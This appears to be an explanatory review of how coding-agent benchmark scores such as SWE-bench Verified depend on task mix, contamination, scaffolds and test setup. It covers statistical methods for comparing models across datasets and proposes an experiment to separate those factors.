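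Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though it still gives the earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. The page is a good example of detailed disclosure. It states that Epoch AI scores models on 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its computers. It also describes the tools and instructions that models receive and the limits on how much text they can process. To prevent models from copying a known fix, the testers give them no internet access and delete all project history from after the original issue.

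The number of tasks varies between evaluators. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, while later Anthropic models attempted all 500. In an extreme case, a model that solves 75% of 477 tasks would fail all 23 missing ones and score 71.6% on the full set. The usual effect is probably far smaller. Epoch AI calculated that leaving 16 tasks out of its own evaluation changed GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points.

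Changes to the test setup can affect scores much more. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, and the models it retested scored significantly higher. Epoch AI gave the new setup a new version number and removed the older scores from its default graph. Without that record, a reader comparing a January score with a March score could mistake the upgrade for progress in the models.

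The review gives an idea of how large such effects can be. DeepSeek's R1-0528 model solved 33% of the tasks with Epoch AI's tools in 2025, but DeepSeek reported 57.6% with the Agentless scaffold. The tasks came from the same benchmark, so a reader who knew the dataset but not the scaffold would misread the 25-point gap.

### What AI companies report

Companies' announcements contain much less detail about the tasks. R&D World (2026) collected the scores that Anthropic and OpenAI had published by June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. These are the coding results for four of the models. Terminal-Bench tests how well agents carry out tasks on the command line.

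| Benchmark | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% | – |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% | 58.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% | 83.4% |

Each result is one overall figure, with no breakdown by language or project. Fable 5's 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro could come from similar scores in all four of the benchmark's languages, or from a nearly perfect score in Python and a much lower one in TypeScript. Some companies also report SWE-bench Multilingual, but only as a single score for all nine languages.

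Evaluators could break down their results by project with little extra work. Martinez and Franch (2026) point out in *What's in a Benchmark?* that SWE-bench's software already calculates results for each project. OpenAI also published the difficulty estimates for SWE-bench Verified, so anyone with the results for individual tasks can report separate scores for easy and hard tasks.

The choice of benchmarks affects how capable a model looks at launch at least as much as any missing breakdown does. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark based on maintainers' standards, compared with 13.4% for Opus 4.8. Depending on the benchmark, a company could say the same model solves 95%, 80% or 29% of real coding tasks. Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 16 points on FrontierCode but by only 6 on SWE-bench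 Verified, where there is little room left to improve.

It can even be unclear which model produced a score. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general use. According to Digital Applied (2026), a summary of the technical documentation, these safeguards stopped Fable 5 in 20.9% of its Terminal-Bench trials, and Opus 4.8 took over the task. Fable 5's score of 84.3% therefore partly reflects the performance of Opus 4.8, an older model.

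The two names are also easy to mix up. The Decoder gives 80.3% as Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Pro, but R&D World's table lists that score for Mythos 5. Anthropic made a similar mistake in its *System Card* (2026) for the two models, the technical report released with them. The changelog shows that, two days after publication, the company corrected several figures that had the name Mythos instead of Fable. The two scores differ by only 0.3 points on SWE-bench Pro but by 3.7 on Terminal-Bench. The distinction still matters because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, describes the same arrangement of one model with two levels of safeguards.

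Digital Applied also reports that Anthropic's scores are averages of five trials at maximum reasoning effort, unless the card states otherwise. Averaging makes them more reliable than scores from a single run. But Anthropic took competitors' scores from their own publications instead of running those models itself. The GPT-5.5 result on Terminal-Bench, for instance, comes from OpenAI's Codex program. A gap between two companies' models in such a table may therefore come partly from different scaffolds and settings.

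When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it acknowledged that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 because, according to its article *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, higher scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. This is why GPT-5.5 has no SWE-bench Verified score in the table. Anthropic continued to publish one, so readers who don't know about OpenAI's decision might mistake the gap for a poor result.

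A company that withdraws a score avoids misleading readers, but it removes a way to compare new models with old ones. It could instead publish the score with the model's training cutoff and the results of a contamination test, such as the one OpenAI ran on its own and competitors' models. Readers could then decide how far to trust the comparison.

### SWE-bench Verified as a safety test

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified partly to help assess dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking severe risks from its models. In 2024, the ability to complete software engineering tasks without help was a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for autonomy, so the choice of tasks could influence which risk level OpenAI assigned to a model.

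OpenAI was concerned that the original SWE-bench understated models' abilities because some tasks were practically impossible. To make a new version, it removed a task if any of the task's three reviewers reported a serious problem, which ruled out 68.3% of the 1,699 tasks they checked. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new version.

SWE-bench Verified contains a larger share of easy tasks than the original SWE-bench. Developers estimated that more than 90% of its tasks would take less than an hour, compared with 77.8% of the original tasks. To check whether this explained the higher scores, OpenAI compared results within each difficulty level. Scores rose there too, most clearly for the easier tasks, so the change in difficulty was only part of the explanation. Few companies publish this kind of breakdown with a new score.

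The hardest tasks matter most for judging autonomy, but only 45 of the benchmark's tasks would take longer than an hour. A model could score 91% without solving any of them. Claude Fable 5's 95.0% is equivalent to solving 475 tasks, so it must have solved at least 20 of the 45, but the score is little evidence of how it would do on projects that take days. If a company based a risk threshold on the overall score, adding or removing easy tasks could move a model across it.

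Contamination can make a model look more autonomous than it is, whereas impossible tasks have the opposite effect. OpenAI described SWE-bench as one of several evaluations of autonomy risk and acknowledged that it covers only a narrow part of that risk. Readers of a safety report would still need to know the mix of tasks and the likely extent of contamination to judge what a SWE-bench score contributes.

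### Who submits to the leaderboards

Many scores on SWE-bench Verified come from companies that want to show what their products can do. Martinez and Franch studied 212 entries on the leaderboards for SWE-bench Verified and the smaller SWE-bench Lite, submitted by 77 groups up to September 2025. Companies made up 58% of the groups, or 79% counting companies that worked with universities. Small companies submitted 52 of the entries.

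In *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, Martinez and Franch (2026) could not determine which language model the system used for 18 of the 133 entries on SWE-bench Verified. They explain that submitters do not have to disclose how they obtained their results, which in their view lets companies take part while protecting their intellectual property. Stricter rules might therefore produce better documentation but fewer entries, although naming the model seems a small burden.

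Selective reporting is harder to detect. A team can test its system with several models, or several times with the same one, and submit only the best result. If a team runs five equally good systems whose scores typically vary by 1.5 points around their average, the best score will be about 1.7 points above that average. This small gain can change the order of systems near the top of a leaderboard.

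Princeton University submitted 21 entries for its mini-SWE-agent, each with a different model. Martinez and Franch recommend this because it shows how much the result depends on the model. They also advise submitters to report training cutoffs and any steps they took against contamination. They found no explicit version numbers for SWE-bench, so two entries could have the same benchmark name even if the tasks or tests had changed between them.

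### Facts a reader needs to interpret a score

- **The tasks:** the benchmark's name and version, how many tasks the evaluators scored, and which ones they left out and why.
- **The mix:** the number of tasks and the score for each project, language and kind of source, along with the size or estimated difficulty of the fixes.
- **The dates:** when each fix became public, the model's training cutoff, and the results of any contamination test.
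- **The help:** whether the model received the faulty function, a failing test or a rewritten description, and whether it could reach the internet or later project history.
- **The effort:** the scaffold, the number of attempts, and the limits on steps, time and spending.
- **The verdict:** which tests a fix had to pass, and whether people also reviewed it.
- **The source of the score:** who ran the test, which model produced the answers, and how many other runs or versions the evaluators tried.

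## How can a comparison control for dataset differences?

Evaluators can control for most dataset differences by testing every model under the same conditions and reporting results separately for each kind of bug. Statistical adjustment can correct for some of the remaining differences, but not for kinds of bug that nobody tested. The right adjustment depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

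A benchmark score is a weighted average, and the formula for two kinds of bug extends to any number of groups:

score = Σ over all groups of (group's share of the bugs × success rate in that group)

In the Google study by Rondon and colleagues, the agent found a plausible patch for 25.6% of the 78 bugs that people reported and 73% of the 100 that automated tools reported. People reported 43.8% of all the bugs, so the overall score is 0.438 × 25.6% + 0.562 × 73%, or 52%. If people had reported 90% of the bugs and the agent had done equally well on each kind, the overall score would have been 0.9 × 25.6% + 0.1 × 73%, or 30%, which is 22 points lower.

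### Equal conditions and results by group

A comparison must first give every dataset the same attempt budget and prompts, because statistics often can't correct for unequal ones afterwards. In the study by Sun and colleagues, large-project bugs always had 200 attempts and assignment bugs had 30, so no regression on those results can separate the effect of attempts from that of source. Counting only the first 30 attempts for each bug removes this difference. The large-project prompts also contained an extra example, and only new runs could measure its effect.

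Evaluators also have to decide which resources to hold equal. A time limit favours fast agents and projects that build quickly, while a spending limit favours cheap models.

A comparison can then publish the success rate and the number of bugs for each group, so that readers can put their own shares into the formula. This works only if the groups are narrow enough. Google's tool-reported bugs combine sanitizer bugs (62% correctly fixed) with test-order bugs (24%). For a team whose tools report 90% of its bugs, using the combined rate gives a prediction that the agent would correctly fix about 40% of all bugs. The prediction would be 58% if all the tool reports came from sanitizers and 23% if they all came from the test-order analyser.

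Grouping tasks by difficulty is also useful. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, studied 45,769 tasks that one agent had attempted, usually several times each. The agent solved half of the tasks on every attempt and a third on none. Al-Haque and Johnson suggest reporting results for each quarter of the difficulty range, which would show whether a better score comes from solving more hard tasks or from solving easy ones more consistently.

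### Paired items

Two models are much easier to compare when they attempt the same bugs. Suppose models A and B attempt the same 100 bugs. Both fix 40, A alone fixes 15, B alone fixes 5, and neither fixes the other 40. A leads by 10 points, 55% to 45%, with a standard error of 4.4 points. If the models had the same scores on two separate samples of 100 bugs, the standard error would be 7.0 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance. Using the same bugs helps because bugs that are easy or hard for both models no longer add noise to the difference.

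*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for paired comparisons and for items that come in related groups. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends them to more than two models, where making more comparisons raises the chance of finding a false difference. In a simulation with four equally good models, testing every pair without a correction produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. In a real comparison of six models on 1,497 exam questions, five of the 15 differences were significant before correcting for the number of comparisons, and three were significant afterward.

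*Continue or Restart?* (2026) compares two scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands, on the same 7,102 coding tasks with Qwen3.5 models. SWE-agent solved 47.3% and OpenHands 33.2%. The 95% range for the 14-point difference is 12 to 16 points. It was calculated by resampling whole repositories instead of single tasks, to account for similarities between tasks from the same project.

Repeated attempts at the same task mostly had the same outcome, with a correlation of at least 0.71. By the design-effect formula used earlier for IntroClass, eight attempts at one task provide about as much information as 1.3 attempts at separate tasks. Adding tasks therefore usually improves the precision of an average more than adding attempts does.

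A comparison can also use paired bugs, as in the C and Java versions of IntroClass. Such pairs are rare because someone has to create the second version.

### Reweighting to a stated mix

Without pairs, evaluators can reweight the results by replacing the benchmark's shares in the formula with those of a stated target mix, as in the Google calculation with 90% human-reported bugs. Reweighting assumes that the bugs within each group resemble those in the target. It can also make a score less precise. The standard error of the Google score rises from 3.3 to 4.5 points because the new score depends almost entirely on the 78 human-reported bugs.

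A different mix can reverse a ranking, but often it doesn't. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, work out a limit on how much the mix can matter. They place every item on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and calculate how far, on average, the items would have to move to match the target mix. Then

largest possible error in the gap between two models = *L* × average distance

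where *L* is the fastest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty. If the average distance is 0.1 and the gap changes by at most 5 points for each tenth of the scale, the error is at most 5 points. A lead of more than 5 points under the target mix is then safe.

Ten of the 25 benchmarks in that study were at least 0.1 away from an even spread of difficulty. An even spread is a reasonable target when nobody knows which difficulties matter, but a company with records of its own bugs has a better target in the spread of difficulty among those bugs.

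*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted the results of 15 models on 57 exam subjects to three different mixes of subjects. In this example, reweighting changed the scores but not the ranking. The best model's score ranged from 77.6% to 79.7%, and its lead over the second model stayed close to 10 points.

### A regression for several differences at once

Bug datasets usually differ in several ways, and dividing the bugs by source, language and length soon leaves too few in each group. A *logistic regression* estimates the effects of these differences together:

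ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *b* + model + source + language + *d* × log₂(length) + (model × source) + task + repository

Here *p* is the probability that a particular model fixes a particular bug, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is the odds of success, and *b* is a baseline. The next three terms adjust the log of the odds for the model, the bug's source and its programming language. Doubling the function's length adds *d* to the log of the odds. If *d* is −0.5, each doubling multiplies the odds by 0.61, so a 50% chance falls to 38% and a 10% chance to 6%.

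The term in brackets, model × source, is an *interaction*. Despite the multiplication sign, it is a separate adjustment for each combination of model and source. If it is zero, moving from contest bugs to large-project bugs multiplies every model's odds by the same factor, and the models stay in the same order. If it is large, changing the dataset helps some models more than others.

The last two terms are *random effects*. Each task and each repository gets its own adjustment, and the method assumes these adjustments follow a bell curve around zero. They account for bugs that are hard for every model and for repositories whose bugs tend to be fixed or missed together.

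Mandujano Reyes found that leaving out the task term loses the advantage of pairing. With a random effect only for the subject of each exam question, the standard error of the difference between two models was 1.57 points, about the same as for unpaired questions. Adding an effect for each question reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a paired test.

*Item response models*, which come from the analysis of school exams, are a simpler relative of this regression. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, use this one for coding agents:

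ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = model's ability + scaffold's ability − task's difficulty

If an agent's model and scaffold have abilities of 1 and 0.5, the agent has a 50% chance on a task of difficulty 1.5 and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 3.5. Few agents appear on more than one leaderboard, but many models and scaffolds do, so this formula can put results from several leaderboards on one scale. Its weakness is that it has no interaction term, so it predicts that an agent with a higher total ability will do better on every task, whichever project the task comes from.

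### When a dataset favours one agent

Nangia, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found a clear exception to that rule in *ISO-Bench*. Their 54 tasks ask agents to speed up vLLM or SGLang, two programs that run language models on servers. The comparison has the same structure, although the tasks are not bug repair. Every agent had 120 minutes per task. An agent succeeded if it worked on the right bottleneck and its code was at least as fast as the developers' version, within a 5% allowance for measurement noise. The last two columns are recalculations.

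| Agent and model | vLLM (39 tasks) | SGLang (15 tasks) | All 54 tasks | Codebases weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18 (46.2%) | 4 (26.7%) | 40.7% | 36.4% |
| TRAE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 (28.2%) | 12 (80.0%) | 42.6% | 54.1% |
| TRAE-Agent, GPT-5 | 7 (17.9%) | 13 (86.7%) | 37.0% | 52.3% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5 | 8 (20.5%) | 12 (80.0%) | 37.0% | 50.3% |

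Claude Code came first on vLLM and last on SGLang. The four agents are within 6 points of each other when all the tasks are pooled, but Claude Code is 14 points behind the next agent when the codebases have equal weight. It would rank first if vLLM supplied more than 75% of the tasks, instead of the actual 72%.

The interaction measures the size of this reversal. TRAE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had odds of success about 10 times as high on SGLang as on vLLM, while Claude Code's odds were only 0.42 times as high. The ratio of these two figures is 24, and it would be 1 if there were no interaction. If we treat all the results as independent, the 95% range is about 3 to 170. The size of the interaction is very uncertain, but chance is a poor explanation for it.

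Both agents in this calculation use the same model, so the interaction is between the codebase and the scaffold. Nangia and colleagues observe that Claude Code tended to choose different solutions from the developers', and that these worked on vLLM but not on SGLang. A single language model judged whether agents had found the right bottleneck, and nobody checked its verdicts against human judgments. The reversal does not depend on those verdicts, though, because Claude Code also ranked first on vLLM and last on SGLang when only speed counted.

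The interaction is smaller in the four-model bug study. DeepSeek-Coder's odds of fixing a bug were 1.3 times CodeLlama's on Defects4J and 3.0 times CodeLlama's on the Java contest bugs, so the interaction is 2.2. Using the earlier estimates for 30 attempts on Defects4J raises the interaction to about 3.

More tasks from the same two codebases would measure the ISO-Bench reversal more precisely, but they wouldn't show which agent is better on codebases in general. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, make this point about scaffolds. They measure how well a ranking of models would hold up with new tasks and scaffolds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with unlimited tasks, this reliability cannot exceed

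variance between models ÷ (variance between models + variance of the model × scaffold interaction ÷ number of scaffolds)

If the two variances are equal, the limit is 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.80 with four. Hardy and colleagues estimate that, across nine agent benchmarks, adding unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10. The same arithmetic applies to codebases, which is a good reason to spread the bugs across many projects, with only a few from each.

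### Kinds of bug that nobody tested

No adjustment can supply results for a combination that is missing from the data. These are the numbers of bugs in the four-model study:

| Source | Java | C and C++ | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large projects | 483 | 106 | 0 |
| Assignments | 860 | 297 | 563 |

A regression without an interaction between source and language would still predict a repair rate for large-project Python bugs, by assuming that source has the same effect in every language. That assumption is risky. DeepSeek-Coder fixed 21.5% of the Python contest bugs, and its predicted rate on large-project Python bugs would be about 18% if the effect of source matched the difference between ConDefects-Java and Defects4J, but about 2% if it matched the difference between IntroClass-C and BugsCpp. The data don't show which assumption is better. Testing the same models on single-function bugs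 from BugsInPy, a collection from Python projects, would provide the missing data.

Adding the missing interaction to the regression would not help, because the Python part of it would have no data. Complicated interactions can be impossible to estimate even when every combination has a result. *DEPART* (2026), a study of models in many human languages, leaves out the three-way interaction between model, benchmark and language because there was only one result for each combination, so a real three-way effect would have looked the same as random noise.

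A benchmark may also have no items at some levels of difficulty. Sun, Yu and colleagues prove that if a model improves only at those levels, no number of repeated runs can reliably detect the improvement. They therefore rewrite existing questions to create new ones at the missing levels.

### When to adjust for length

Functions in large projects may be longer partly because large projects need more complicated code. Length would then be one reason large-project bugs are hard, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect the evaluator wants to measure.

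Suppose a model fixes 40% of bugs in short functions and 10% of bugs in long ones, whether the bugs come from contests or projects. If 90% of contest bugs and 30% of project bugs are in short functions, the model fixes 37% of the contest bugs and 19% of the project bugs. Adjusting for function length reduces this gap from 18 points to zero. The adjusted gap is useful to a researcher studying whether project code is harder than contest code of the same length, but a company estimating how many of its own bugs the model will fix needs the unadjusted results.

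Adjusting for one property can also remove the effect of another. Al-Haque and Johnson predicted which tasks their agent would solve from features of the developers' fix, such as the number of separate edits, and features of the repository, such as its size. Given a random solved task and a random unsolved one, they could identify the solved task 85% of the time from the fix features alone, 84% from the repository features alone, and 86% from both together. The two sets of features evidently contain much the same information, so it is hard to say how much of the difficulty comes from each. Part of the overlap may arise because the tasks came from two collections, and both sets of features could help to tell the collections apart.

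A logistic regression on all the features was right 75% of the time, compared with 86% for methods that allow sharp steps and combinations of features. A single length term may therefore adjust too little and leave some of the effect of length in the estimated effect of source. Comparing bugs within narrow bands of length avoids this, as long as each band has bugs from both sources.

### Matching the analysis to the question

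Evaluators can use the same results to answer different questions, but not with the same analysis.

| Question | Weights | Length | What to rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| How skilled is the model in general? | Equal weight for many kinds of bug | Not adjusted, but with results by length | Model, averaged over several scaffolds |
| How useful will it be at one company? | The company's own mix | Not adjusted | Model and scaffold together |
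| Why does it do worse on one dataset? | Matched groups | Reported with and without adjustment | Either, with everything else held constant |

When measuring general skill, the variety of tasks matters more than their number. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. Their benchmarks include web browsing and customer service as well as coding, so the gain for bug repair alone could be smaller.

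Evaluators should also define what they mean by skill. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, found widespread weaknesses in *construct validity*, or how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises reviewers not to treat a benchmark as valid just because it is widely used.

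A company's question is easier in one respect, because it can test the exact agent it plans to use. In the nine benchmarks, the reliability of rankings was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models alone. The rankings of fixed combinations hold for new tasks of the same kind, so the company still has to choose test tasks that resemble its own work. It could classify a few hundred of its past bugs by source, language and size to find how much weight to give each kind of task.

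To explain a gap, evaluators have to change one thing at a time, and existing datasets rarely allow that.

### An experiment to separate source, language, length and exposure

Researchers could start with an open model and collect 1,200 single-function bugs whose fixes appeared after its training cutoff. Half would come from large projects and half from contests. For each of Java, Python and C++, each half would contain 100 bugs in functions of up to 50 lines and 100 in longer functions. No repository would supply more than five bugs, and no contest problem more than one.

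| Factor | How the experiment would vary it |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Two copies of the model each train on the fixes for a different random half of the bugs |
| Language | Equal numbers of bugs in three languages, plus a sample that people translate into the other two |
| Length | Short and long functions from both sources, plus a sample lengthened without changing their behaviour |
| Source | Large-project and contest bugs matched for repair size, language and length |

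For the exposure test, researchers would have to put all versions of a translated or lengthened bug in the same half. Otherwise, a copy of the model could learn the fix from another version. They could lengthen a function by moving the code of the helper functions it calls into the function itself. The function would use this added code, unlike the unused code in some rewritten benchmarks.

Both copies would use the same scaffold and have ten attempts at each bug. Every prompt would contain the faulty function, a short description of what it should do and one failing test. Reviewers would judge the patches that pass the tests without knowing which copy wrote them.

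The regression would need an exposure term and an interaction between exposure and source. The interaction would show whether seeing the fixes helps more with large-project bugs. Researchers would run the regression with and without length. If the gap between sources were 15 points without length and 5 points with it, differences in length would account for about two thirds of the gap.

The comparison between sources is the weakest part of the design because researchers can't randomly assign bugs to a source. Even after matching, large-project and contest bugs would differ in purpose, style and dependence on other code, and the source term would combine the effects of all these differences.

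The experiment would also measure some effects more precisely than others. If the two copies had different results on a fifth of the bugs, the margin of error for the effect of exposure would be about 2.5 points. For the gap between sources, it would be about 6 points overall and 11 points within a single language, assuming repair rates near 50% and a correlation of 0.1 within repositories. Measuring the gap in each language would therefore require several times as many bugs.

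Adding the fixes in a final round of training might also make the model memorize them better than it would in ordinary training, where each fix is a tiny part of the data. Researchers could check this by including some fixes once and others ten times.
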